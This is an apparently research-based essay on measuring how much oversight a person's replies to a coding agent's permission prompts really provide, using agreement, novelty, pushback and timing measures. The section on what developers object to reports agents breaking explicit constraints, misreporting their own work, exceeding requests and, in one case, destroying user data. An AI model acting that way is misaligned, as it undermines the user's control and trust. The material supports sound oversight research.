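Peer prediction is a way to reward people for careful answers when nobody can check those answers. It scores each person by comparing their answers with someone else's. In the simplest version, two people earn a point whenever their answers match, so two reviewers who approve everything would earn the maximum score without reading anything.

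Dasgupta and Ghosh (2013), in *Crowdsourced Judgement Elicitation with Endogenous Proficiency*, call this "blind agreement" and correct for it by subtracting the agreement expected from how often each person gives each answer. In each pair below, both reviewers have the same rates and make errors independently, and 1% of proposals are bad.

| Both reviewers | Agreement | Agreement expected from habits alone | Difference |
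|---|---|---|---|
| Approve everything | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| Reject a random 3% | 94.2% | 94.2% | 0 |
| Catch 13.6%, falsely reject 3% | 94.0% | 94.0% | 0.02 points |
| Catch 90%, falsely reject 3% | 94.1% | 92.6% | 1.5 points |

The pair that never looks has the highest agreement in the table, and the correction rightly reduces its score to zero. Shnayder, Agarwal and colleagues (2016), in *Informed Truthfulness in Multi-Task Peer Prediction*, extend the idea to more than two possible answers, so it could cover reviewers who approve, reject or ask a question. They prove that under their scheme, leaving aside the burden of the work, honest effort earns strictly more than any strategy that ignores the case.

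The third row shows why these methods are of little use for ordinary permission prompts. Across 100,000 shared proposals, the two weak reviewers would both reject about 108, compared with 96 if they were rejecting at random, but a count of that size varies by about ten through chance alone. No team has 100,000 commands that two people have reviewed separately, and most permission prompts have only one reviewer. The methods are better suited to pull requests with several reviewers, and to faults that are fairly common.

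The Dawid–Skene algorithm can also get stuck when most reviewers are careless. Suppose two of three reviewers approve everything and the third sometimes rejects. The algorithm begins by giving each rejected proposal a one-in-three chance of being bad, and its equations give the same estimate in every later round. The replies fit equally well whether the third reviewer is the only one paying attention or is rejecting at random.

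Filtering out people with unusual answers could make this worse by removing the one careful reviewer. *Balancing Quality and Variation* (2025) tested several common filters on data annotators and found that some were far more likely than others to remove honest people who disagreed. Most real spammers answered much like good annotators, and the few that the filters could reliably identify tended to give fixed answers. Even fixed answers are weak evidence of spam with permission prompts, since a careful reviewer of a good agent also says yes nearly every time.

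Agreement above chance doesn't prove that anyone checked, either. Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown (2016), in *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth*, point out that people can coordinate on cues that take little effort to notice. Students who grade each other's essays might all go by length or grammar. Two programmers who both reject any command containing "delete" and approve the rest would agree far more often than chance without examining what any command would do. Gao and colleagues prove that when such cues exist, no scheme based only on people's reports can guarantee that careful, honest evaluation earns the highest reward.

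Their remedy is to compare some answers with a trusted evaluation and pay a constant reward for the rest. They show that this needs fewer trusted evaluations than the schemes they examined that combine such checks with peer prediction. Dasgupta and Ghosh had dismissed random checks as too wasteful at the necessary scale. Checks are more practical for permission prompts, because whoever plants a dangerous command already knows the right answer and needs no expert to evaluate it. Programmers also aren't paid for each approval, so a payment scheme would have no reward to adjust. If a team can run even a few tests with planted commands, they will usually reveal more than any analysis of agreement.

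How a team records its approvals also matters. In *Can You Undo It?*, Waghmare and Sufi (2026) propose five classes for how reversible an agent's action is, and they drafted ratings for 536 tools with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150. He supplied the first nine ratings interactively, with explanations, and one of those followed an AI recommendation. He approved AI-proposed ratings in batches for another 139 and left the last two unrated for lack of evidence.

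Waghmare and Sufi do not present Sufi's approval of all 139 suggestions from the AI as agreement between two raters. They report no measure of inter-rater agreement and state that approving suggestions is not independent annotation. They also report that some of the suggestions were wrong. One recommended the "no effect" class for a browser tool because the AI had missed the tool's option for naming an output file. About half of the 148 final ratings matched the draft, but Waghmare and Sufi do not treat that as an estimate of accuracy. A harness could record similar distinctions by logging whether a person answered a prompt individually, approved it as part of a batch, or accepted a rating that the agent had already filled in.

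## Judging a reply by its length and novelty

A catch rate describes how a person tends to reply. The agent can also read the text of each reply, which may contain a condition, a correction or a fact that the agent lacked.

### What a word count can tell

Length is the easiest property of a reply to measure. A word count needs no language model, and it identifies most bare approvals, because a one-word "ok" can't include a condition or a reason. *AURA* (2025) describes a survey chatbot that treats length as one of four signs of a good answer, with a score that rises until the answer reaches 29 words. Another sign is self-disclosure, which the system measures by counting pronouns. The two scores had a correlation of 0.856, but this hardly confirms either of them, since longer answers usually contain more pronouns.

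Ivey, Field and Xiao (2026), in *What Makes a Good Response?*, tested whether measures like these predict a useful answer. They had a language model rate 16,940 answers from 343 research interviews by how much each contributed to the study's findings, then compared how well ten measures predicted that rating. An increase of one standard deviation in an answer's relevance to the research question predicted an increase of 0.536 standard deviations in its rating, compared with 0.048 for length. Long answers may still be better on average, because they have more room for something relevant, but length adds little to the prediction once relevance is known. The same model rated both relevance and contribution, which may have strengthened the link between them. People also expect to talk at length in an interview, but not when responding to a permission prompt.

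Comments on code are closer to what an agent receives. In *Predicting Usefulness of Code Review Comments using Textual Features and Developer Experience*, Rahman, Roy and Kula (2018) studied 1,116 comments at one company and counted a comment as useful if the code's author then changed the code within ten lines of it. About 55% of the comments met this definition. They did not test length, but they tested five other features of the text, such as readability and the share of questions. A model using only those features was right 56.6% of the time, barely better than calling every comment useful, while a model using only the reviewer's experience was right 65.4% of the time.

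In *Hold On! Is My Feedback Useful?*, Ahmed and Eisty (2025) built two kinds of model to predict whether a reviewer's feedback is useful. One kind used dozens of hand-picked features, including word count, and the other worked directly from the words. On a standard measure of prediction quality, the feature-based models beat earlier models by 9 to 18 percentage points and the text-based models beat them by 13 to 42, so a reviewer's choice of words seems to matter more than the number of words.

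Length is a poor measure of the oversight information in a reply to an agent. The three-word reply "No, wrong database" should stop the agent at once, while a pasted paragraph praising its thorough analysis might run to a hundred words and give it nothing to act on. Reviewers also tend to comment less as they gain experience with agents, so a short reply may come from someone who knows the work well. A harness can use a word count to identify replies too short to contain a condition, but a person or another system has to read the longer ones.

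### Three ways to measure novelty

The novelty of a reply is what it adds to what the agent had already said or could have predicted.

The easiest measure to compute is word overlap. The harness removes common words such as "the", then counts how many of the reply's remaining words also appear in the agent's message. A reply that uses only the agent's words may be an echo. But Rahman and colleagues found that useful comments shared more vocabulary with the code under review than other comments did, with a median similarity of 0.24 against 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1. The harness can account for both possibilities by comparing the reply with both the agent's message and the project's files. A word that appears in the files but not in the message is a good sign, because the person did not get it from the message.

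Surprisal takes more work to measure, because it requires access to a language model's probabilities. It is the negative base-2 logarithm of the reply's probability, so a reply with a one-in-four chance has a surprisal of 2 bits, and one with a one-in-1,024 chance has 10 bits. The harness should calculate the probability given the conversation so far, because a paraphrase of the agent's proposal would be unlikely on its own but is fairly easy to predict right after the proposal.

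*Tell Me About Yourself* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2019) used surprisal to measure how informative answers were in a study of about 600 gamers that compared a chatbot survey with an ordinary online form. When Ivey and colleagues tested the measure on interviews, average surprisal per word did not significantly predict how much an answer contributed. Total surprisal did, but only as a proxy for length.

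The measure that takes the most compute is how much the reply changes the agent's next action. The harness runs the agent twice from the same point, once with the real reply and once with a bare "ok", and compares the proposed commands without executing them. Because an agent can propose different commands after identical input, the harness may need to run each version several times.

Researchers who study code review use a simpler version, which checks whether code within ten lines of a comment changes afterward. According to *Characterizing the Usefulness of Code Review Comments in Scientific Software* (2026), it comes from a Microsoft study by Bosu and colleagues, who found that changes one line away separated useful comments from useless ones with the fewest errors. Some of those changes would have happened without the comment, and researchers can't rerun a human author to identify them,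 but a harness can rerun an agent without the reply.

### Four replies to one proposal

Suppose an agent is tidying a database for a programmer and writes, "I found four tables that nobody has queried since March: orders_old, sessions_tmp, staging and audit_2023. Shall I drop them?" Dropping a table deletes it and its data. The programmer might reply in four ways.

| Reply | Words | New content words | Surprisal | Change to the command |
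|---|---|---|---|---|
| "ok" | 1 | 0 | 2 bits | None |
| "Yes, drop the four tables that nobody has queried since March." | 11 | 0 | 15 bits | None |
| "The coffee machine on our floor has broken." | 8 | 4 | 60 bits | None |
| "Yes, but not the staging table." | 6 | 0 | 11 bits | Spares one table of the four |

The surprisal figures are assumptions, and a real model would give different ones. The count of new words leaves out "yes", "ok" and common words, and treats "table" and "tables" as the same word.

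Ranking the replies by length puts the paraphrase first. Ranking them by how little they overlap with the agent's words puts the coffee machine reply first. It gives the staging exception no credit, because "staging" and "table" are the agent's own words and "not" is often on the list of common words that the measure ignores. A harness that uses overlap should therefore count words such as "not", "only" and "except".

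The coffee machine reply also ranks first by surprisal, and it probably would with any language model. The rest of the order depends on how the harness calculates surprisal. The paraphrase ranks above the exception by total surprisal, and even "ok" ranks above the exception by average surprisal per word, with 2 bits against 1.8.

Only the last measure identifies the exception. It works here because it compares the commands regardless of permission. The remark about the coffee machine doesn't authorise anything, so the agent should ask again, but about the same four tables.

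Even this measure captures only a reply's influence, which may be harmful. "Yes, and drop customers too" would change the command and might destroy the company's records. The result also depends on the agent, since one that ignored the exception would show no change. And a programmer who had spent ten minutes confirming that all four tables were unused might also type "ok", so a reply that changes nothing doesn't prove that the person didn't check. In the study by Rahman and colleagues, one reviewer's comment, "Only check postable services?", counted as useless because no code changed, though the reviewer had evidently read the line.

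### Why surprise is not relevance

Surprisal measures how improbable a reply is overall, whereas the likelihood ratio compares the reply's probability when the action is bad with its probability when the action is good. A remark about a coffee machine is extremely and equally improbable in both cases, so its likelihood ratio is 1.

Suppose programmers ask for the staging exception, in whatever words, 20% of the time when that table is still in use and 0.5% of the time when it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 40, so a request for the exception raises the risk that the table is in use from 1% to about 29%. The request is far more informative than the reply about the coffee machine, even though it is far less surprising.

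Random typing is an extreme case. Xiao and colleagues give "afasf asfasf afyiasfaf asf" as an example of what an unwilling survey respondent might enter. Few strings are harder for a language model to predict, which is a good reason to score relevance separately, as they did.

### How much of the result came from the person

A more elaborate measure uses surprisal to estimate a person's share in a finished piece of writing. Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, start with a person's input, *x*, and the text that an AI produces from it, *y*. They calculate the surprisal of the text without the input, *I*(*y*), and with it, *I*(*y* | *x*). The human contribution is the share of the surprisal that the input removes:

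φ = 1 − *I*(*y* | *x*) / *I*(*y*)

If a text has 100 bits of surprisal without the prompt and 40 with it, the score is 0.6.

To test the score, Xie and colleagues took news articles, poems, and abstracts of papers and patents. They asked language models either to polish the original text or to write a new one from a summary, a title or, except for poems, a subject of a few words. The score fell as the person supplied less. They then showed people 1,500 pairs of examples and asked which had the larger human contribution. The majority's choice matched the score for 95.93% of the pairs. The two scores in each pair differed by more than 0.1, so the comparison didn't test close cases.

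A harness could apply the same formula to replies, with the reply as the input and the agent's next command as the output. Both calculations would include the earlier conversation. A bare "ok" would score near zero because the proposal had already made the command predictable. The staging exception would score high because the agent was unlikely to drop only three tables until the programmer objected to one. The harness wouldn't have to rerun the agent, since it needs only the probability of the command the agent produced.

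Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) show in *Likelihood Is Not Authorship* that this score can easily mislead. They asked models to write a news article from a title and include eight meaningless codes, such as "PX-7A9-A11". The codes raised one model's average score from 0.55 to 0.75. In a smaller comparison, adding the codes raised the score more than replacing the title with a summary of the article did.

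They then kept each article fixed and changed only what the evaluating model could see. One model's articles averaged 85% human when the evaluator saw the full prompt and 15% when it saw the prompt without the codes. In another version, they added the codes to the end of existing articles, and showing the codes to the evaluator raised the score in all 2,100 combinations of article and model.

The score for a whole text is an average of the scores for its parts, weighted by each part's share of the total surprisal. Amin, Lu and Yin give the example of an article whose body has 400 units of surprisal and scores 0.40, followed by a line of codes with 100 units and a score of 0.95. The codes make up a fifth of the surprisal, so the total is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.95, or 0.51. The weights don't depend on importance, and rare strings have a lot of surprisal for their length.

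The same thing could happen by accident with a permission prompt. A programmer types "ok, ref OPS-4471", and the agent copies the ticket number into a comment beside its command. Suppose the command has 10 bits of surprisal and the reply explains none of them, while the comment has 30 bits and the reply explains 95% of them. The score would be about 0.71, although the programmer has contributed nothing to the decision about the tables.

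Ignoring all codes and numbers would not solve the problem, since the number in "use account 4471" is the information the agent needs. Amin, Lu and Yin suggest reporting which parts of a text the score comes from, and a harness could do this too. If nearly all of the score comes from a comment and almost none from the list of tables, the reply has had little effect on what the agent will delete.

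Deciding which parts matter still requires judging their relevance, but a language model may be able to do that. In a study by Ivey and colleagues, people rated interview answers for relevance to the research question. They agreed with one another at 0.71, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The better of the two models tested agreed with them at 0.69. For a permission prompt, the model would judge if the reply is relevant to whether the action is safe and wanted.

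### Replies written by the user's own AI

Some replies will come from another AI. A programmer might let an assistant answer the agent's prompts, or paste the agent's message into a chatbot and send back whatever it produces. Such a reply might read, "Approved. Before dropping sessions_tmp, check that no other table refers to it, and keep a backup of audit_2023 for seven days."

This reply is fairly long, uses words the agent didn't, and changes what the agent does next. It would score well on every measure so far, even if the programmer had read neither message.

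The reply may still be useful, since the backup is a sensible precaution and the assistant could have found a real fault. The agent can treat it as a second automated check on whether the action is safe, though if both systems run on similar models they may overlook the same things. The reply is no evidence that a person looked at the tables, and it is a poorer guide to what the programmer wants, because the assistant can rely only on what the programmer has told it or what it can infer.

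The text alone doesn't show who wrote a reply. Amin, Lu and Yin prove that this limits any method that uses only the finished transcript. Suppose a reply would deserve a contribution score of 0.8 if the programmer wrote it and 0 if an assistant did, with identical transcripts. Any single estimate must be wrong by at least 0.4 in one of the two cases, and the safest estimate, 0.4, is wrong by 0.4 in both. A better language model would not help, because it would have the same text.

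This is a worst case. If very few of a harness's users have assistants that answer for them, it will usually be right to assume that a person wrote the reply. That assumption becomes riskier as such assistants spread, and a longer reply may even become evidence that an assistant wrote it. A hasty "no wait not staging" could then be better evidence of a human author than three polished sentences.

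Amin, Lu and Yin recommend keeping records of how a text was written, such as revision histories and authenticated logs. A harness could record whether a reply came from the keyboard, the clipboard or another program. This would help identify whether a person wrote the reply but can't prove it, because people paste their own notes and software can imitate typing.

### Naming a detail of the action

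Research on conversation offers a different way to judge a reply, by how well it shows that the person understood. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) describe "grounding" as the process in which speakers and listeners try to reach a shared belief that the listener has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. People look for positive evidence of understanding because they would often be wrong to infer it from a lack of complaint. Clark and Brennan describe three common forms of this evidence: continued attention, an acknowledgement such as "uh huh", and a next remark that fits what came before.

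Clark and Schaefer, in *Contributing to Discourse*, had earlier set out five types of evidence, roughly from weakest to strongest. Each has a counterpart in replies to an agent:

| Type of evidence | What the programmer might do |
|---|---|
| Continued attention | Stay in the session while the agent explains |
| Relevant next contribution | "Then rebuild the indexes." |
| Acknowledgement | "ok" |
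| Demonstration | "Yes, but not the staging table." |
| Display | "Yes: orders_old, sessions_tmp, staging, audit_2023." |

Ranking display above demonstration suits speech better than text. In an example from Clark and Brennan, one person reads out a book's number, "F six two", and the other repeats it. The repetition is good evidence of understanding because the main danger is mishearing. Mishearing isn't a risk with a written prompt, but a programmer can copy four names without thinking about any of them. For written replies, a demonstration is usually better evidence than a display, because the person has to use the information.

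A reply that gives a plausible next step can also mislead. A programmer might write "Then rebuild the indexes" after understanding the proposal or after skipping it. A reply that makes an exception for one table is harder to produce by accident, since the programmer has to connect that table with a reason to keep it.

A more useful test than length or surprisal is whether the reply names a detail that bears on the action's risk. The best details are ones the agent did not supply and can check. If the programmer writes "orders_old still feeds the refunds job", the agent can look for that job. Details that don't fit are also informative. "Yes, but keep the invoices table" suggests a misunderstanding if no such table is on the list, and the agent should resolve it before dropping anything.

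In the interviews that Ivey and colleagues analysed, however, specificity only weakly predicted an answer's contribution once relevance was taken into account (0.056). A ticket number and a table name are both specific, but only the table name helps identify what should be kept.

Even a demonstration is evidence only that the person understood the proposal, not that the proposal is sound.

A relevant detail can still make the rest of an approval more informative. In the two-state model, the reviewer catches 80% of bad proposals and rejects about 18% of good ones when examining them. If the programmer would mention the staging table only when examining the proposal, the exception shows that the programmer examined this one. The approval of each of the other three tables then has a likelihood ratio of about 0.24 instead of 0.89, and lowers a 1% risk to 0.25%.

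The agent should assume little more than that. The programmer may have noticed "staging" because they use that table every day, and may know nothing about audit_2023.

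## Judging a reply by what it contradicts, corrects or asks

An agent usually learns more from a reply that goes against its proposal than from one that accepts it. The size of the difference depends on how often people accept.

### Why a rare "no" outweighs a common "yes"

Before a reply arrives, the changes it could make to the agent's risk estimate must average to zero, weighted by how often each reply occurs. The weaker reviewer in the earlier calculation approves 96.9% of proposals, and each approval lowers a 1% risk estimate by about 0.11 percentage points. The other 3.1% are rejections, so each one must raise the estimate by about 3.4 points, or 31 times as much, to balance the approvals.

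This arithmetic fixes only the ratio between the two changes, and for someone who rejects prompts at random both are zero.

A question or condition attached to a "yes" can also carry information. A bare approval leaves the agent to guess whether the person would have refused a bad action. "Yes, if last night's backup worked" leaves less to guess, because it names a condition for the approval. If the backup failed, the agent does not have permission to continue.

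A question can also be evidence. Suppose programmers ask "Does anyone still use audit_2023?" 10% of the time when someone does use that table and 1% of the time when nobody does. The likelihood ratio is 10. If the risk that the table is in use was 1% before the question, it rises to about 9% even before the agent looks for the answer.

*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) measured how much objections help a chatbot. Models revised their answers with and without seeing 1,000 pieces of negative feedback from real conversations, including requests for clarification. A large model fixed the user's problem in 70% of cases without the feedback and 89% with it, while a small model went from 26% to 53%. The large model could have anticipated most of the complaints, so the feedback made the difference in only about a fifth of cases.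 These figures are rough because the model that judged the revisions agreed only weakly with people about whether a real user's problem had been fixed.

Objections are less dependable as training data than as signs of a poor answer. *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (2025) found that most negative feedback followed an unsatisfying answer, but training on that feedback improved results on one benchmark and not on a harder one.

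### Pushback in recorded coding sessions

*SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) presents a dataset of almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, containing more than 229,000 user prompts. The developers had installed Entire.io, a tool that logs sessions and links them to the resulting code, and had agreed to publish the logs in public GitHub repositories. They are early adopters, and about 16% of the sessions come from Entire.io's own repository. The dataset lacks sessions in which a developer abandoned the agent's work entirely, so it may leave out some of the strongest objections.

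A language model read each prompt along with the conversation before it, and chose one of four labels:

| Label | What the user does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | Supplies missing context, corrects a mistake or changes direction | "you changed the wrong file" |
| Rejection | Refuses or reverses the work without offering a fix | "undo that" |
| Failure report | Reports that the work is broken | "the tests are failing" |
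| No pushback | Moves on, builds on the work or asks a question | "good, also add unit tests" |

In the Claude Code sessions, users pushed back after 45.7% of prompts and interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns. By comparison, Claude Code users reject about 3% of permission prompts. One reason for the difference is that most SWE-chat messages follow finished work, when the person can see a result and may be writing because something needs to change.

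Where pushback is this common, each instance is weaker evidence. By the same calculation as before, a message with pushback changes the estimate only about 1.2 times as much as one without, while an interruption changes it about 21 times as much as an uninterrupted turn. Many interruptions come just as the agent finishes planning. The step that ends Claude Code's planning mode makes up 0.1% of all tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption, though some of these may be users rejecting the plan.

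The labels are uncertain. Two people who independently labelled 90 prompts chose the same label out of four for 88.9% of them, and agreed on whether a prompt was pushback for 94.4%. The model that labelled the full dataset matched human labels on only 67% of 100 prompts with four categories and 79% with two. Baumann and colleagues chose it over a somewhat more accurate model because it was much cheaper. If it mislabels 21% of prompts across the dataset, the true share of pushback could be from about 25% to 67%, depending on whether it mostly misses pushback or mostly applies the label wrongly. A harness that used this model to decide whether a single reply was pushback would be wrong about one time in five.

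### What developers object to

Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 sessions, 5,785 of them from SWE-chat, in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*. They used a model to find episodes in which a developer corrected or resisted the agent, then had it check whether the conversation supported each one. Of the 29,896 episodes, 16,118 passed. In many of the others, the model had criticised the agent although the developer had shown no dissatisfaction, or had assumed a failure that the log did not show. Two experts reviewed 200 of the episodes that passed and judged 93% genuine.

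| What the agent had done | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broken an explicit constraint | 38.3% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 27.0% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.6% |
| Written faulty code | 17.8% |
| Misdiagnosed the project or the problem | 11.6% |
| Gone beyond the request | 10.2% |
| Run a command incorrectly | 2.9% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because an episode can have several labels. The two most common complaints are about what the developer asked for or meant, which the developer knows best. Complaints like these are better evidence about whether an action is wanted than about whether it is safe.

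In about 90% of the episodes, the developer lost only effort and trust, while 11 episodes caused damage that was hard to reverse. In one of those, an agent's change to a cloud configuration destroyed user data, and the developer objected only afterwards.

Tang and colleagues could study only complaints that developers typed into the chat. A developer who fixes a small bug without mentioning it leaves no complaint in the log, so an agent can't treat the absence of complaints as approval.

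Agents can also mistake a question for an objection. One developer asked why a slide was showing in landscape. The agent assumed this was a complaint and changed the format. The developer then explained that the whole presentation should be in landscape. The agent should have answered the question before changing anything.

### Separating pushback from the next step

Many replies give the agent more work without criticising what it has done. Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, define pushback as a reaction against the agent's work or claims. The user might correct the agent, reject its work, interrupt it, or change direction because of something it did. Pushback does not include accepting the work and giving the next step, answering the agent's question, or adding information the agent could not have had. Asking for an explanation doesn't count either, but a question does if the user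 is doubting the agent's choice or pointing out a case its answer doesn't cover.

These rules differ from the ones behind the SWE-chat labels. In the earlier database example, an agent proposed dropping the tables orders_old, sessions_tmp, staging and audit_2023. The two sets of rules would probably classify replies to it as follows:

| Reply | Baumann and colleagues | Kim and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
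| "No, leave them alone." | Rejection | Pushback |
| "What is sessions_tmp for?" | No pushback | No pushback |
| "Doesn't the refunds job read orders_old?" | No pushback | Pushback |
| "On second thought, archive them." | Correction | Pushback only if the agent's work prompted the change |
| "Dana needs staging until Friday." | Correction | No pushback if the agent couldn't have known |

The reply about Dana shows that pushback and oversight information are different. Kim and colleagues were looking for reactions against the agent's work, so it makes sense for them to exclude a fact the agent had no way of knowing. But that fact should still stop the agent from dropping the table. A harness that measures oversight information should count any reply that gives the agent a reason to change or check the action, even if the agent made no mistake.

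A harness can also find what a reply contradicts without assigning a label. Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, calculate the probability of each word in a model's answer with and without the user's next message. A word's score is the logarithm of its probability with the message divided by its probability without it. In their example, a user asks for only "yes" or "no", gets a full sentence and complains. The complaint makes the extra words less probable.

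Suppose the probability of the word "staging" in the agent's proposal falls from 0.5 to 0.05 when the model is given the programmer's reply, while the probabilities of the other table names hardly change. The score for "staging" is −3.3 bits, so the programmer is probably objecting to that table. Kleine Buening and colleagues report that irrelevant messages have little effect on the scores, so a remark about a broken coffee machine would probably not be mistaken for an objection. But the method can't determine whether the programmer is right about the table.

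### Predicting the reply in advance

If software could predict what a person would reply, a harness could count only what differs from the prediction. For example, it might generate 20 simulated replies to the proposal to drop the four tables. If 19 are bare approvals and none mentions the staging table, a real "ok" adds almost no information, but a real request to keep that table would count. The harness would compare the meaning of the replies, so an unusual way of saying "yes" wouldn't count. It would still have to check that a difference was relevant to the action.

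Kim and colleagues built a simulator to compare coding agents, but it could also do this. It infers from a recorded session what the user wanted, what they required before accepting the work, and what prompted each request. After every turn by a new agent, it checks the work against those requirements and replies in the user's style.

They tested the simulator on 89 sessions, and another model rated how closely each simulated reply matched the real one in content and style. The simulator scored 53.2 out of 100 for single replies and 44.9 when it wrote three in a row. On content alone, which matters more here, it scored 49.5 for single replies. With scores this low, many differences between the simulated and real replies would come from the simulator's mistakes and not from anything informative in the person's reply.

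A harness would probably do worse in a live session, because it would have only the conversation so far. The simulator's model of what the user wanted came from the whole recording, including the replies it then had to predict.

The simulator's errors would also distort the baseline. In 52% of replays, it asked at least once for work that the real user had never requested, which could make an ordinary approval look unusual. In 96% of replays, a competing simulator that relied on a script of the user's recorded messages let the agent continue at least once where the real user had stepped in. Using that simulator as the baseline would make far too many objections look surprising.

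Kim and colleagues' simulator also assumes that the user reads every command and its output. If a real user approves a faulty command without reading it, their "ok" would differ from the simulator's prediction, but it wouldn't be a considered judgement that the command is safe.

### Changes of taste and wrong objections

Some objections express a preference rather than point out a fault. Don-Yehiya and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for a pasta recipe and later says it should be vegan. A model classified only 47.9% of the negative feedback in their data as applicable to everyone who asked the same question. *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents* (2026) reports that people often mentioned a preference, such as a brand of toothpaste, only after seeing the agent go against it.

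An agent should follow such a correction because it is direct evidence of what the person wants. The correction also shows that the person looked at that part of the result, but it is little evidence that they would notice a dangerous command, so the agent shouldn't count it as a caught safety fault.

An objection can also be mistaken. Suppose the programmer writes "No, the refunds job uses orders_old", but the job switched to another table last year. The agent no longer has permission to drop the table, so it should explain what it found and ask again. The objection shows that the programmer was paying attention but that their knowledge of the database is out of date.

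Agents should be slow to conclude that an objection is wrong, because they may be worst at recognising a valid one when they could not have found the problem themselves. Don-Yehiya and colleagues had a large model choose between a smaller model's answers with and without a known error fixed. The large model chose the corrected answer 87.7% of the time on questions where it could fix the error without feedback, but only 72.2% of the time where it had needed feedback.

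### Frequent objections and silent checks

Some reviewers object to a great deal, and a high rejection rate can look like careful work. Tanveer (2026), in *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, tested this with AI reviewers on 100 olympiad mathematics problems. One model solved 52 of them correctly. The same model then reviewed its own answers, as did a model from another company and a much weaker model. The likelihood ratios below follow from the counts:

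| Reviewer | Wrong answers rejected | Correct answers rejected | Likelihood ratio of a rejection | Likelihood ratio of an approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model | 41 of 48 (85%) | 18 of 52 (35%) | 2.5 | 0.22 |
| Model from another company | 27 of 48 (56%) | 1 of 52 (2%) | 29 | 0.45 |
| Weak model | 2 of 48 (4%) | 0 of 52 | Too few to estimate | 0.96 |

The model reviewing its own work rejected more than twice as many answers as the model from another company, but it was worse at distinguishing correct answers from wrong ones (d′ of about 1.5, compared with 2.2). Its approvals were still stronger evidence that an answer was correct, because it approved few wrong answers, though it also rejected 18 correct ones. Its approvals were informative only because it rejected wrong answers more often than correct ones. A reviewer who rejected half of all answers at random would object almost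 as often but provide no information.

A detailed objection can also be baseless. In one case, the self-reviewing model rejected a correct answer by citing a fact about circles that did not apply, and the answer changed from 17 to 7. The first model changed its answer after three of the 18 mistaken rejections, and all three new answers were wrong.

The study covers AI reviewers and problems with a single correct answer, so it doesn't estimate how often people object wrongly. But the same calculation applies to human reviewers, and the number of objections alone can't show whether a reviewer can tell good proposals from bad ones.

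A measure based on objections also misses careful checking that ends in a bare "ok". It will underrate careful people most when they work with a good agent, because they have little to object to. A person's earlier replies can help the agent interpret such an "ok".

### What past objections add to a later "yes"

A record of well-aimed objections makes the same person's later approvals better evidence. Suppose a new reviewer is equally likely to be careful, with a catch rate of 90%, or careless, with a catch rate of 13.6%. Both reject 3% of good proposals. One past reply can change what their next approval is worth:

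| Past reply | Probability that the reviewer is careful | Likelihood ratio of the next approval | A 1% risk after that approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| Rejected a bad proposal | 87% | 0.21 | 0.21% |
| Rejected a good proposal | 50% | 0.50 | 0.50% |
| Approved a bad proposal | 10% | 0.81 | 0.81% |

One correct objection more than halves the risk that remains after the next approval. A mistaken objection makes no difference here because both kinds of reviewer reject good proposals equally often. If careless reviewers rejected good proposals more often, a mistaken objection would be evidence that the person is careless.

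The agent needs a way to confirm that an objection was correct. Its own agreement is weak evidence, because the model in Tanveer's study sometimes accepted bad criticism. A failing test, or a search that finds the refunds job still reading the table, is much stronger evidence.

The record should include misses as well as successes. Ten correct objections are impressive if the person saw 11 bad proposals, but much less so if they saw 100. Misses are harder to count because the agent may learn of them only when something breaks. Seeded tests avoid this problem by planting known errors for the person to catch.

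The agent should also keep separate records for each kind of fault, since a reviewer who reliably notices a misread request may never have caught an unsafe command. Recent objections should count more than old ones, because a reviewer who was careful in the morning may be approving everything by the afternoon.

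## Using time, inspection and variation, and combining the signals

An "ok" looks the same whether a programmer typed it after a minute of checking or before reading anything. The harness can often distinguish the two cases because it can record when the reply came, what the person opened before replying, and whether the timing and inspection change from one prompt to the next.

### Time

A minimum reading time is the shortest time in which someone could have read a proposal. The agent's message about the four unused database tables had 19 words. Brysbaert (2019) reviewed studies of reading speed and estimated that adults silently read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words a minute. At that speed, the message takes about five seconds to read. Doubling the speed to allow for fast readers gives a minimum of 2.4 seconds. A programmer who approves one second after the message appears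 has almost certainly not read all of it.

That minimum covers only the time needed to read the message. Checking the database's logs to see whether any job still uses audit_2023 might take two more minutes. Someone who replies "ok" after six seconds could have read the message but had no time to look anything up.

Words per minute are a poor guide to how long a shell command takes to review, because one character can change what the command deletes. A team could instead time colleagues who have agreed to read sample commands carefully, and set the minimum review time so that only the fastest 5% of those readings fall below it. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), a consultation draft on human review of algorithms' decisions, similarly suggests going through the process several times with reviewers to estimate how long they need. The authority considers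 a review less meaningful when the reviewer has less time, but it sets no ideal time because that depends on the context.

A very fast reply is strong evidence that the person did not read what they were replying to, because reading takes time. A slow reply is weaker evidence that they did read it, since they may have been making coffee or, in code review, may not have opened the pull request yet.

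Suppose that 1% of people who examine a proposal reply faster than the minimum, because they had followed the agent's work before the prompt appeared, while 70% of people who don't examine it reply that fast. If the prior chance that a person examined the proposal was 15%, a fast reply lowers it to about 0.3%, and a slower reply raises it only to 37%. The harness can make slow replies somewhat more informative by not counting time the person spends in another window.

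In 2023 ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, reported with The Capitol Forum that doctors at the health insurer Cigna signed refusals to pay claims within seconds, without opening the patients' files. Software compared the diagnosis on each claim with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for it. Where the two did not match, the doctors signed the refusals in batches. Internal documents showed that they refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One former Cigna doctor said it took "all of 10 seconds to do 50 at a time".

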